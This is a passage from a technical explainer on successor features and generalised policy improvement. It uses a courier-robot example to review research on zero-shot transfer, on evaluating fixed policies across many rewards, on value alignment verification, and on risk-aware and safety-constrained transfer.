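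Unlike GPI, this does not require storing and searching a library of policies, but it loses the library's guarantee. If the networks are inaccurate for z_r, no stored policy sets a minimum return for the new one. A 2026 variant by Zheng and colleagues restores such a minimum. It learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, then makes one ordinary policy improvement step for each new reward. According to Di Ventura and colleagues, the variant performs well in practice, although it is not guaranteed to be optimal.

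Models that produce policies for many rewards in this way are often called behavioural foundation models. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues applied the idea to whole-body control of a humanoid. They extended forward-backward representations to learn from expert examples of competent movement as well.

### Four rooms with every error computed

In large environments, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the features, the library or the training. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore compared the three approaches in a four-room gridworld with 104 states, four actions and no randomness. At this size they could compute the optimal policies, successor features and successor measures exactly, and trace each error to its source.

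The rooms were divided into square blocks, and GPI and universal successor features used one feature per block. Blocks of 4 × 4 cells give 9 features, blocks of 2 × 2 give 36, and single cells give 104. The test rewards peaked at a goal and fell off around it. Single-cell features can reproduce such a reward exactly, but larger blocks can only approximate it.

The table shows what happened as the number of features, or of components in F and B, increased.

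| Source of error | Library with GPI | Universal successor features | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies the method can't represent | grows if the library stays the same size | none | dominant, but shrinks |
| Rewards the features can't express | shrinks to zero | shrinks to zero | none |
| Inaccurate learning | smallest | larger, and grows | larger, and grows |

The total error was similar for all three methods. For GPI, finer features reduced one error and increased another, as the regret bound predicts. The other two methods had to generalise across a larger space of tasks instead, which made their learned values less accurate.

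Di Ventura and colleagues fixed the number of training tasks at four and sorted the runs by how far the test task lay from the nearest one. Distance contributed to errors in both GPI and the other methods, but for different reasons. GPI lacked a policy suited to the distant task, while the other methods learned less accurately because their networks fit best near the rewards on which they trained.

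These comparisons depend partly on how the experiment modelled each method. GPI used a table that could represent each policy's successor features exactly, so its learning error came only from gaps in the data. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations used a simple model with one adjustable component per training task, and a deep network might generalise better or worse. The study reports medians over 50 random seeds, with bands showing the middle half of the results. These bands exclude the worst quarter of the runs, which would matter most to a customer with an unusual reward.

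### Which rewards to practise on

Methods without a library have to choose training rewards, and the usual choice is to draw weight vectors uniformly from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that most of these rewards teach the agent very little. For weights z of length 1, the variance of the return across policies depends on how much their expected feature totals vary in the direction of z. Averaged over random directions, it is

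(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d

where d is the number of features and the λs are the variances of the totals along d perpendicular directions. If these variances add up to 10, the average is 0.2 with 50 features and 0.01 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same return, and errors in training can hide the difference. (The average shrinks only if extra features add little to the total variance, which happens when a body can move in only so many ways.)

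Bendib and colleagues instead take the training rewards from recorded behaviour. They cut the recordings into stretches, add up the discounted features in each stretch, and scale the sum to length 1. The resulting vector gives the reward weights under which that stretch scores highest. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw the training tasks from it.

Bendib and colleagues tested the method on 12 standard tasks with simulated bodies. A cheetah had to run and walk in both directions, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk, run and flip, and a four-legged robot had to stand, walk, run and jump. The agents trained on a fixed dataset without further access to the environment. For each test task, they received the rewards of 5,120 random states, a procedure taken from Touati, Rapin and Ollivier's comparison *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*. The rewards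 were not guaranteed to lie in the span of the learned features.

The new training rewards improved results by 20% on average. They did better than uniform sampling in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as well in the other two. Most of these comparisons used successor features, with various ways of learning φ, but forward-backward representations also improved for all three bodies. With 750 or 1,000 features, agents trained on uniform rewards almost failed on the cheetah and walker tasks, while those trained on the new rewards remained fairly stable.

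Each score is an average over the tasks for one body and over five training runs. An agent that scores 900 on three tasks and 100 on the fourth therefore has the same average as one that scores 700 on all four. The method also raised what Bendib and colleagues call the lower bound of performance, which refers to the weakest way of learning features, not the worst reward.

The gain may also come with worse performance on rewards that these tasks don't cover. People readily think of running, jumping and flipping when they design a benchmark, and Bendib and colleagues chose training rewards to resemble such plausible behaviour. Mixing in uniformly drawn rewards lowered the scores on the same tasks in almost all cases. Those scores don't show how either agent would handle a reward for something rare in the recordings, and Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrepresent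 such behaviour. For the courier, recordings without a trip to D would contain no training rewards that involve vases.

### Finding out the reward by acting

The 5,120 labelled states give the agent a lot of information before it takes its first step. A person who rates a robot's behaviour as it happens can't provide such a list in advance. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) studies an agent that can already produce a policy for any weights but has to discover the right weights by acting.

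At each step, their algorithm picks the weights z that maximise

ψ(s, z) · ŵ + √β · u(ψ(s, z))

where ŵ is the current estimate of the true weights. The first term is the return that the policy for z would earn if the estimate were right. The function u is large when that policy would lead to features the agent has rarely observed, and β determines how much this counts. If each feature marks a region of the environment, u favours policies that visit neglected regions.

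Bagot and colleagues present this as a proof of concept on a 9 × 9 grid, with rewards that the features can express. They bound the regret by a sum of the uncertainty terms but don't show how fast that sum grows. Using gradients to search for the best z gave unstable results, so they drew random candidates and picked the best.

This agent could correct the courier's missing weight on vases only by breaking a vase. Its uncertainty would be greatest for the vase feature, so the second term would draw the robot towards D.

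### More reliable successor features

Accurate successor features matter in all of these experiments, but standard training doesn't guarantee them. Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for the current state toward a target that contains the estimate for the next state, and it treats that target as fixed. With neural networks, this process can oscillate or diverge. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) adjust both estimates to reduce the squared difference between the current estimate and the target.

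If the environment is random, the squared difference includes the variance of the target, which biases the result. Averaging the target over N possible next states divides this variance by N, but usually requires a simulator that can repeat an action from the same state.

They also record how often each possible combination of features will occur, discounted over time, and not just the total of each feature. The reward can then be any function of the features rather than a weighted sum. For the courier, taking three parcels and breaking one vase would have its own entry, so a customer could assign any reward to that combination.

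In all five environments, Shrirao and colleagues' method achieved a higher final return than versions that treat the target as fixed. However, the agents learned the tasks one after another, so the final return includes practice and doesn't measure the first attempt. The convergence proof covers versions of the algorithm that draw tasks at random, but the experiments used the sequential version. The method also minimises an average squared error, but GPI's guarantee requires a limit on the largest error.

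### What the averages measure

| Experiment | Unseen rewards | Who chose them | In the span? | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, Barreto and colleagues | 250 in sequence | random draws from a chosen range | yes, with the exact features | Q-learning, policy reuse | average over 30 runs |
| Robot arm, Barreto and colleagues | 8 | researchers | yes | deep Q-learning | average over 30 runs |
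| First-person room, Barreto and colleagues | a selection | researchers | yes, except in one test | three Q-learning agents | average per task over 10 runs |
| Four rooms, Di Ventura and colleagues | peaks around goals | researchers | only with one feature per cell | exact optimum | median over 50 seeds |
| Simulated bodies, Bendib and colleagues | 12 | standard benchmark | not guaranteed | uniform training rewards | average over tasks and 5 runs |

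None of these experiments included a search for the reward on which the agent does worst. In four of the five, people chose the rewards or their shape. Di Ventura and colleagues warn that existing benchmarks may hide the weaknesses of particular representations. The results are good evidence that an agent can adapt quickly to rewards like those tested.

These results are much weaker evidence about a policy that stays fixed while the reward changes, because in every experiment the agent received the new reward or observed it while acting. If an agent had followed one fixed policy through all 250 tasks in the navigation test, its return from objects would have been a weighted sum of the objects it collected. Each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so the expected return from objects is zero for any fixed policy, whatever it collects. An agent can do better only by changing its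 behaviour when the weights change.

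## Testing one policy on many rewards before deployment

A robot that ships with a fixed policy won't adapt to its customers. The engineer can still find out beforehand how it will do for many of them, even without knowing who they will be, because she can score the finished policy under any reward weights she chooses.

### One evaluation for all weights

Scoring is cheap because a fixed policy has the same successor features for every customer. If ψ^π holds these totals from the start state, the policy's expected return under weights w is

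J(w) = ψ^π · w

A fixed policy's score is a linear function of w. The GPI policy the engineer built for w = (1, 0) has totals of 2.187 parcels and 0.729 vases, so scoring it for a thousand customers takes two thousand multiplications and no further runs.

These totals have to come from a new evaluation of the finished policy, not from the library. Under (1, −10), the highest library value in A is 1.62, but the finished policy's totals give a value of −5.103.

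If the engineer knows the dynamics, she can compute the new totals with the Bellman equation for successor features, using the finished policy's action in each state. Otherwise, she can run the policy and count the totals directly. One run is enough for the courier because nothing in its environment is random.

In a random environment, she has to average over many runs. Suppose there are ten features, and the discounted total of each lies between 0 and 1 in any run. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 1,200 runs put all ten averages within 0.05 of their expected values with 95% probability. A hundred features would take about 1,660 runs. The number of customers doesn't affect either figure, although large weights in a customer's reward magnify the remaining errors.

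### What a finite set of tests determines

An outside tester may see only the scores, not the counts. If the scores are exact, d tests are enough to determine the return under every reward in a d-dimensional span, as long as the weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others.

For the courier, d is 2. Suppose the tester learns that the GPI policy earns 2.187 under (1, 0) and −5.103 under (1, −10). The first score is the parcel total, and the difference between the two scores, divided by 10, is the vase total, 0.729. The tester can then predict that the policy will earn exactly 0 under (1, −3). A score of 0 would add no information about the policy, but the test is a useful check because any other score would mean that one of the three scores is wrong or that one of the rewards isn't in the span.

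Running many tests establishes little by itself. If a hundred tests all give vases a weight of 0, each one measures only the parcel total, and the policy could have broken any number of vases with the same results.

### Why the worst case is at a corner

The engineer usually doesn't have a list of customers, but she may know limits on their weights, such as that nobody values a vase at more than 10 parcels. The possible weights then form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. It contains infinitely many weight vectors, but the policy's lowest return and highest regret both occur at corners.

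To see why, let w₁, …, wₖ be the corners. Any w in the polytope is a weighted average of them:

w = c₁w₁ + … + cₖwₖ

where the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Because J is linear,

J(w) = c₁J(w₁) + … + cₖJ(wₖ) ≥ minⱼ J(wⱼ)

since an average can't be lower than its lowest part. For regret, let J*(w) be the best achievable return under w. By the earlier limit for combinations of solved tasks,

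J*(w) ≤ c₁J*(w₁) + … + cₖJ*(wₖ)

Subtracting J(w) from both sides shows that the regret at w is at most the same weighted average of the regrets at the corners, so it can't exceed the largest of those regrets.

For vase penalties from 0 to 10, the polytope is a line segment with corners (1, 0) and (1, −10). The table gives the results from A.

| Policy | Return at cost 0 | Return at cost 10 | Regret at cost 0 | Regret at cost 10 |
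|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.187 | 0.62 |
| Policy 2 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.567 | 0 |
| GPI policy for (1, 0) | 2.187 | −5.103 | 0 | 6.723 |

Testing each policy at the two corners of the range is enough to bound its regret for every customer in between. Policy 2 is never more than 0.567 below the optimum, while the GPI policy can be as much as 6.723 below it. At a cost of 5, the GPI policy's regret is 3.078, slightly below the average of its two corner values. An engineer who wants to limit the largest regret would ship policy 2, even though GPI improved on it for the weights she originally wrote down.

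She can also check at the corners how much the GPI policy improves on the best library policy, without knowing the optimum. This lead is smallest at a corner, by the same argument with the library in place of all possible policies. Here it is 0.567 at one end and −6.723 at the other.

If each of the d weights has its own range, the polytope is a box with 2^d corners, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty. The lowest return is still easy to find, because it occurs when every feature with a positive total has the lowest weight in its range and every feature with a negative total has the highest. In a polytope of another shape, a linear programme can find it. The highest regret is harder to find because the best achievable return may come from a different policy at each corner. The engineer can enclose the box in a simpler region with only d + 1 corners and test those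 instead. The resulting limit on regret is valid for every customer in the box, but it may be far above the true maximum.

### How errors grow

Real test results contain errors, and the choice of tests then matters much more. Suppose each result is off by at most 0.05 and the tester wants to predict the return under (1, −10) without testing it. One pair of tests is (1, 0) and (1, −0.1):

(1, −10) = −99 · (1, 0) + 100 · (1, −0.1)

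The prediction multiplies the first result by −99 and the second by 100, so it can be wrong by 199 × 0.05 = 9.95. With (1, 0) and (0, −1) instead,

(1, −10) = 1 · (1, 0) + 10 · (0, −1)

and the prediction can be wrong by at most 11 × 0.05 = 0.55. In general, the largest possible error is 0.05 times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Both pairs are linearly independent, and with exact results they would be equally good.

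An error of 9.95 is large enough to reverse the decision. The policy's true return is 2.187 under (1, 0) and about 2.114 under (1, −0.1). If the tester measures 2.137 and 2.164 instead, the predicted return under (1, −10) is about 4.85, well above policy 2's 1.62. A careful tester would notice that these results imply −0.27 broken vases, which is impossible. But replacing that number with 0 still gives a prediction of about 2.14, which is also higher than policy 2's return.

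Predictions between the tested rewards don't have this problem. Inside a polytope with the tested rewards at its corners, the coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1, so if the results at the corners are accurate to within 0.05, so are the predictions everywhere inside. Testing extreme rewards is therefore better than testing mild ones and extrapolating. But the extreme tests require more precise measurement, because an error in the vase count affects the return ten times as much under (1, −10) as under (1, −1).

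The bad prediction also requires the two results to be wrong in opposite directions, which can happen if they come from separate runs. If the tester scores the same runs under both sets of weights, both results depend on the same average counts. Extrapolating then gives exactly the return that those counts imply under (1, −10), however close together the two tests are, except that it still magnifies rounding and similar errors. A tester who also keeps the counts can compute that return directly, without extrapolating.

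### Data for several policies and many rewards

Counting from one start state doesn't show how a policy will do elsewhere, and an engineer may want to compare several policies in every state. Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, study how much data this takes. Each policy has its own set of rewards, either a finite list or a convex set such as a polytope. The tester knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and can choose actions while collecting data.

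They call a method (ε, δ)-PAC, short for "probably approximately correct", if it eventually stops and, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its estimates are within ε of the truth. "All" covers every policy, every reward in that policy's set and every state. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the tester must be able to get from any state to any other. (The courier qualifies if it starts again in A after each exit.)

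The lower bound comes from environments that are easy to confuse. Suppose an alternative environment produces nearly the same data as the true one, but some policy's value under some reward differs between them by more than 2ε. No estimate can be within ε of both values, so the tester must collect enough data to tell the environments apart. Russo and Pacchiano prove that, as δ approaches 0, any valid method needs on average at least about T · log(1/δ) steps. T depends on the alternative that is hardest to rule out when data is collected in the best possible way.

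The pair of a policy and a reward that needs the most data therefore determines how much data is needed in total, and the other pairs don't add to it. This works because the rewards are already known, so the data are used only to estimate the transition probabilities, and the same estimates can be used for every reward.

T is difficult to compute, so Russo and Pacchiano replace it with a larger quantity:

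U = max γ²ρ² / (4ε²(1 − γ)²ω)

The maximum is over policies, their rewards and states s. Here ρ is the largest difference between the value of any state and the average value of the state that follows s, and ω is the share of steps in which the tester is in s and takes the policy's action there. The tester should therefore spend more time in states where the outcome of the next step could matter a lot. If a reward is the same in every state, ρ is 0 and the tester has nothing to learn.

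With γ = 0.9, ρ = 1, ω = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, U is 810. When δ is small, the algorithm needs at most about 4U · log(1/δ) steps, or roughly 9,700 for δ = 0.05. Reducing ε to 0.05 raises this to about 970,000. It is not known how far U exceeds T, so the algorithm may use more data than necessary.

The difference used to define ρ is linear in the reward, so its largest absolute value over a polytope of rewards again occurs at a corner, which linear programmes can find. If the set contains every reward between 0 and 1, the reward with the largest absolute difference is 1 in some states and 0 in all others.

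Russo and Pacchiano tested the algorithm in four types of small environment with at most 31 states. In one, a swimmer moves along a chain of states against a current, and an agent acting at random takes exponentially long to reach the far end. Over 30 repetitions with three policies each, the algorithm was accurate in every environment, while two earlier methods for collecting such data had mixed results. One of them, GVFExplorer, ignores how hard states are to reach when deciding what to sample. For the set of all possible rewards, Russo and Pacchiano report the average error over rewards that are 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere. The guarantee covers the largest error over the whole set, which the experiments don't measure.

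### The baseline for regret

Evaluating the policy gives its return at each corner, but computing regret also requires the best achievable return there. In the courier's environment, this is easy to find because only a few routes exist. In an unknown environment, the tester has to learn a good policy for each corner, and training separately for each of M rewards would take M times as much training as for one.

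Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that the cost needs to grow only with the logarithm of M. They consider runs of exactly H steps, without discounting, in an environment with S states and A actions. The M rewards are known in advance and lie between 0 and 1 at each step. With high probability, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum for every reward, using about

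SAH³ log M / ε²

runs, up to further logarithmic factors. Going from 10 rewards to 1,000 therefore triples the main term. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better as long as log M is at most S. For larger M, an existing method that prepares for all possible rewards needs about S²AH³/ε² runs, however many rewards there are.

The algorithm works in phases. For each reward, it keeps an optimistic estimate of what its candidate policies can earn. It then reruns the policies it has just used and computes a cautious estimate from the new data alone. A large gap between the two estimates means the algorithm still has too little data, so it trains on that reward more often in the next phase. All rewards share one model of the transitions, so training on one can help with the others.

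Earlier bounds with nearly the same main term also had an extra term that matters unless ε is very small. In the best of these bounds, the extra term is about S²AH⁴ log M / ε. For S = 10, A = 5, H = 6 and ε = 0.1, ignoring logarithms, the main term is about 1.1 million runs and the extra term is about 6.5 million.

These formulas show how the required number of runs grows, but they greatly overstate how many a typical problem needs. In experiments with random environments of this size, Chen and Zhang estimated that their algorithm reached an average worst-reward error of 0.1 after about 1,240 runs with 4 rewards and 3,153 runs with 128, or 2.54 times as many runs for 32 times as many rewards. The algorithm needed fewer runs than four competing methods for 10 of the 11 numbers of rewards tested, with eight repetitions each.

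A near-optimal policy gives both a lower and an upper bound on the regret. Suppose the learned policy for one corner earns 1.60 and is guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the optimum. The best achievable return is then between 1.60 and 1.65, so if the policy under test earns −5.10 there, its regret is between 6.70 and 6.75. The tester also has to evaluate the learned policies, which Russo and Pacchiano's definition allows because each policy can have its own rewards. But their results assume discounting, so their guarantee doesn't combine directly with the guarantee of near-optimality.

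### Short tests for a robot with values of its own

A customer may not care about the exact return and only want to know whether the robot is good enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest test that answers this question, much as a driving test certifies a driver. They call a policy ε-value aligned with a reward if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

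where V*(s) is the best achievable return from s and V^π(s) is the policy's. In other words, its regret is at most ε wherever it starts. If ε is 0, the policy is exactly aligned.

This is stricter than a test from A alone. Under (1, −10), the GPI policy for (1, 0) falls short of the optimum by 6.723 when it starts in A, but by 8.3 when it starts in C, where it could have left with two parcels. The corner argument applies to each state separately, so a policy that is ε-aligned at every corner of a polytope is ε-aligned for all the weights inside. For vase penalties from 0 to 10, policy 2 is ε-aligned with ε = 3. It does worst when it starts in D and the vase penalty is 0, because it leaves three parcels behind.

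The short tests rely on the assumption that the robot is rational, which here means that it acts optimally for some reward function of its own. The robot's reward must also be linear in features that the tester knows. The tester starts with the customer's optimal policy and its successor features, ψ*. For each state s, each optimal action a and each worse action b, the robot's weights w′ have to satisfy

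w′ · [ψ*(s, a) − ψ*(s, b)] > 0

If they satisfy all of these conditions, changing an action in the customer's optimal policy never improves it under the robot's weights, so that policy is optimal for the robot too. Every action that is worse for the customer is also strictly worse for the robot, so a rational robot never takes it.

For the customer with weights (1, −10), the optimal policy is policy 2, and the eight rows of its successor features give four conditions. The ones for A, B and C all require a positive weight on parcels. The one for D is

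−3w′₁ − w′₂ > 0

so the robot must value a vase at more than three parcels. Two conditions are therefore enough to certify any rational robot. A robot with weights (1, −2) fails the second. From A it would spare the vase, but from D it would break it.

The number of questions needed depends on what the tester can ask. If the robot can report its weights, one question is enough. If it can only report its reward for particular states, the tester needs at most one question per feature. If the tester asks about the robot's value function, at most k(m + 1) questions are needed, where k is the number of features and m is the largest number of states that can follow one action. The tester can also ask which of two runs the robot prefers. Brown and colleagues argue that the number of random comparisons needed to approximate the conditions grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

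GPI policies don't always meet the rationality assumption. Suppose the library contains only policy 1, and the engineer and the customer both have weights (1, 0). A robot that reports its improvement weights passes the test because they match the customer's. But the robot still exits from A with one parcel, which isn't optimal for those weights, and the test can't detect this because it checks only the weights.

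Brown and colleagues also prove that two test environments can be enough to certify a rational robot for every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the reward isn't linear in known features. Suppose the customer rates a state at 0.6, where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The robot can stay there or accept a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. It should stay in the first environment, where the chance of the best state is 0.55, and gamble in the second, where the chance is 0.65. If it does both, its own rating of the state lies between 0.55 and 0.65. With γ = 0.9, ratings within 0.05 of the customer's in every state guarantee a regret of at most 1. The test counts as two questions, but each requires the robot's choice in every state.

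### Policies that reveal only their actions

Without the rationality assumption, the tester can only watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment if the policy may be random. A robot that takes a bad action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there.

The engineer who built the GPI policy is in a better position because she can check its choice in each state. For the courier, this takes four checks. Under (1, −10), the policy for (1, 0) acts correctly in A and B but wrongly in C and D, so it would pass a test of only A and B.

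In larger environments the tester has to select states, and Brown and colleagues compare three ways of doing so:

- **Critical states** are those where the best action is worth much more than the average action. With a threshold of 2, the only critical state for this customer is D, where the GPI policy fails. With a threshold of 4 there are none, and every robot passes.
- The second method uses the states behind the conditions on the weights, after removing redundant conditions.
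- The third uses the states along runs that would teach the customer's reward to a learner.

None of the three ever fails a robot that acts optimally, but each can pass one that doesn't.

In random gridworlds with 50 misaligned robots, tests of the robot's weights or preferences made no mistakes. The method based on teaching runs was nearly perfect, and the method based on the conditions needed fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots. Testing at critical states required many more questions, and their number grew with the size of the grid even when the reward was just as simple.

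Brown and colleagues also ran an experiment in a driving simulator without an explicit reward function for either the human or the robot. They collected a simulated human's preferences between pairs of trajectories and used them as test questions. The best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. The experiment judged these classifications by each robot's agreement with the simulated human on a much larger set of questions, so it didn't check how the robots drove.

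In a small pilot using the researchers' own preferences, the best accuracy was 72% on a set of reward functions chosen so that roughly half were aligned. The researchers counted a reward function as aligned if a trajectory that was optimal for it seemed reasonable to them. They acknowledge that this check gives no information about states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches.

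## What tests on many rewards leave out

Testing a fixed policy at the corners of a set of rewards is enough to bound its return for every customer whose reward is in that set. But a robot can do well on every test and still fail its customer if the features leave out something the customer cares about, if the customer cares about more than the average return, or if the robot works in conditions that differ from those of the test.

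### Events that no feature counts

Suppose C is somebody's private room, which the robot enters whenever it moves from B to C. The engineer's features count parcels and vases, but none counts these entries. The GPI policy for (1, 0) enters the room at its second step, so its discounted total for the missing feature is 0.9. If a customer subtracts 5 for each entry, the policy's return falls from 2.187 to 2.187 − 4.5 = −2.313.

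No test on parcels and vases could reveal this, because those tests determine two totals, 2.187 and 0.729, which don't limit the third. If an equally long route outside the room reached the same parcels, a robot that took it would get the same score as the GPI policy under every weighting of parcels and vases.

The most thorough remedy is to record the policy's visit counts instead of selected events. From A, the GPI policy takes the actions y, q, v and z, with discounted counts of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. An engineer who keeps these counts can later apply any penalty to the move from B to C without running the robot again. Somebody still has to think of the private room, and the state has to contain the relevant facts. If the customer minds only when a person is in the room and the state doesn't record this, the engineer can't use the counts to tell harmless entries from harmful ones.

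The counts also bound how much events that nobody has thought of can lower a policy's return. The GPI policy's counts add up to 3.44, so if unlisted events can't lower the reward by more than 5 per step, they can lower that policy's return by at most 17.2. Policy 1 exits after one step, so it can lose at most 5. An unlisted penalty of only 0.35 per step would cancel the GPI policy's lead over policy 1, if policy 1 avoids the penalty by leaving at once.

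### Rewards that depend on the past

Even a full record of visit counts is enough to calculate average reward only when rewards are attached to single steps. Suppose a robot passes a light in the hall and then one on the stairs, and can leave each on or off. One robot tosses a coin at the start and treats both lights the same way, while another tosses a new coin at each light. Both leave each light on in half of their runs, so their visit counts are the same if the state on the stairs doesn't include the hall light. But if the reward is 1 when the lights match and 0 otherwise, the first robot always gets 1 and the second averages 0.5.

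The usual remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. If the state on the stairs includes whether the hall light is on, a feature can count how often the agent leaves the stair light on while the hall light is on. But each remembered yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten facts can multiply it by 1,024.

An engineer can test a finished policy on a new reward without running it again, by keeping complete recordings of the test runs and scoring them under that reward. If each return lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 2,100 runs are enough to estimate the average returns under a thousand such rewards, all to within 0.05, with 95% probability. The number of runs needed grows logarithmically with the number of rewards, whereas it doesn't depend on the number of rewards when they lie within the span of the features. The calculation requires the engineer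 to fix the thousand rewards before looking at the recordings.

### The same average with different risks

Successor features are averages over runs. Suppose one robot breaks one vase in every run, while another breaks ten vases in one run out of ten and none in the rest. If they deliver the same parcels and we ignore discounting, both robots get the same score under every weighting of the features, even though a customer with ten irreplaceable vases would not consider them equally good.

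Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024), in *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, keep the differences between runs. Each run has its own pattern of discounted visits, M, which they scale to add up to 1. For a reward r attached to states, the return of that run is

G = (1/(1 − γ)) · Σₓ M(x) r(x)

where the sum is over all states x. The ordinary successor representation averages M over runs. Wiltzer and colleagues instead learn the probability distribution of M, which they call the distributional successor measure. It doesn't depend on the reward, so anyone who has it can compute the whole distribution of returns for a new reward without further training.

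They illustrate this with a robot that reaches a fork and turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. Suppose the returns are 0, 6 and −9, respectively. The expected return is 0, the same as for a robot that never earns or loses anything, but this robot loses 9 in a third of its runs. One measure of such a risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst x% of runs. Here, the CVaR for the worst 40% is −7.5.

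A system can't store every possible pattern of visits, so Wiltzer and colleagues approximate the distribution with a fixed number of patterns of equal weight. A neural network generates the states in each pattern. Training moves the set of patterns for one state towards a target set, which is made by discounting the patterns for the next state and adding the current state to each.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum and in a grid where random wind pushes the robot towards the corners. For rewards not used in training, its predicted distributions of returns were much closer to the true ones than those of three alternatives. One of these simulated long runs with a learned model of the dynamics, and its errors accumulated from step to step. Under one reward in the grid, one of two policies had the higher average return, but the other had the higher average over its worst 40% of runs.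 The method ranked the policies correctly by both measures. Methods that learn only the average number of visits to each state must get at least one ranking wrong.

Rare disasters remain difficult to represent. With 50 patterns of equal weight, for example, each represents 2% of the runs, so a disaster that happens once in a thousand runs would share a pattern with ordinary runs. The method also requires the reward to be a fixed function of the state, because random rewards can be correlated with the robot's route.

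To check one finished policy, the engineer can keep the feature totals of every test run as well as their average. This would distinguish the two robots in the vase example after a few dozen runs. But even if none of 1,200 independent runs contains a disaster, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a disaster in any one run is below about 0.25%, or one in 400.

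Her shortcut of testing at the corners still works for CVaR. If one customer's weights are an average of two other customers' weights, the worst 40% of runs for that customer may not be the worst 40% for either of the others. That customer's CVaR is therefore at least the average of theirs, so the lowest CVaR in a polytope of rewards is at a corner.

### Taking risk into account when building the policy

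These checks come after GPI has chosen its actions, and GPI chooses them by expected return. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replace the expected return with the entropic utility,

U = (1/β) · log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) · Var[R]

where R is the return of a run and β sets the attitude to risk. A negative β lowers the score of a policy whose return varies a lot.

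When β = −0.1 and each broken vase has a weight of −1, the approximation on the right gives −1 for the steady robot and about −1.45 for the other, although both break the same number of vases on average. With a weight of −10, the scores are −10 and −55, because the variance grows with the square of the weight. The second robot's exact utility at that weight is about −77, so the approximation understates the danger when losses are large.

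To compute the approximation for any weights, Gimelfarb and colleagues store the variances and covariances of the feature totals along with the successor features. GPI then takes the action with the highest approximate utility. Gimelfarb and colleagues prove a version of the improvement theorem for this method. In runs of limited length, if every estimated utility is within ε of its true value, the new policy's utility falls below that of the best library policy by at most 2ε per remaining step.

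Even with a library of risk-averse policies, GPI can miss the best risk-averse policy for a new task if it compares them by expected return. In one example, a robot crosses a grid with two types of trap. One library policy is the best risk-averse policy when both types carry a penalty of 20, and the other is the best when neither carries a penalty. In the new task, only the first type carries a penalty of 20. GPI did not find the best risk-averse policy when it compared the two policies by expected return, but it did when it compared them by entropic utility, which led it to combine parts of both.

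Gimelfarb and colleagues also added dangers to the four rooms and the robot arm from Barreto and colleagues' first experiments. Some cells in the rooms had traps that rarely went off but ended the run when they did. Over 128 tasks, the risk-aware agent collected less reward than ordinary GPI, but its failures became rarer, while ordinary GPI's became slightly more frequent. Most of the robot arm's danger zones surrounded targets it had never trained on. The risk-aware version failed considerably less often there and usually hovered near the target, just outside the zone.

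For the robot arm, the system learned the distribution of each feature's total separately and ignored how the totals vary together, so it could miss a disaster that happens only when several totals are high in the same run. The entropic utility also doesn't cover CVaR, which Gimelfarb and colleagues leave to future work.

### Limits that the policy has to respect

A courier's customer may prefer to limit the number of broken vases rather than set a penalty for each one. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* that plain GPI doesn't guarantee that the new policy will respect such constraints.

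Feng and colleagues add the constraint to the reward as a penalty weighted by λ, and run GPI on the combined values. For the courier, exiting from C is worth 2 and going on to D is worth 2.7 − 0.9λ. If λ is above 0.78, GPI exits and breaks nothing. If λ is lower, the vase breaks as before. The right λ depends on the task and the limit, so they estimate it from the library's values. They assume that some random mixture of library policies meets the limit.

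A limit on broken vases can fall between the numbers broken on the available routes. If the customer accepts a discounted average of up to 0.3 broken vases, the best permitted policy takes the route through D in about 41% of runs and policy 2's route in the rest, for an average of 1.85 parcels. A GPI policy that takes one fixed action per state either breaks too many vases or gets only 1.62 parcels.

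Feng and colleagues bound how far their policy falls short of the optimum, including the loss from giving the constraint the wrong weight. But the bound applies to the reward and the constraint combined, so it doesn't by itself show that the policy respects the limit. In their simulated tests, the method entered unsafe states less often than the alternatives. The method's constraints limit averages, so a robot that breaks ten vases in 1% of its runs and none in the rest meets an undiscounted limit of 0.1 vases per run.

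Aerospace systems often use a separate backup controller, which takes over just before the main controller would reach an unsafe state. It works without using the robot's reward or features, but someone has to define the unsafe states in advance. Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents alongside such a controller. In one task, a simulated satellite had to inspect another without crashing or wasting fuel. Their agents used as little as one eighteenth of the fuel used by agents trained with a standard method, and all the agents did about equally well on the inspection.

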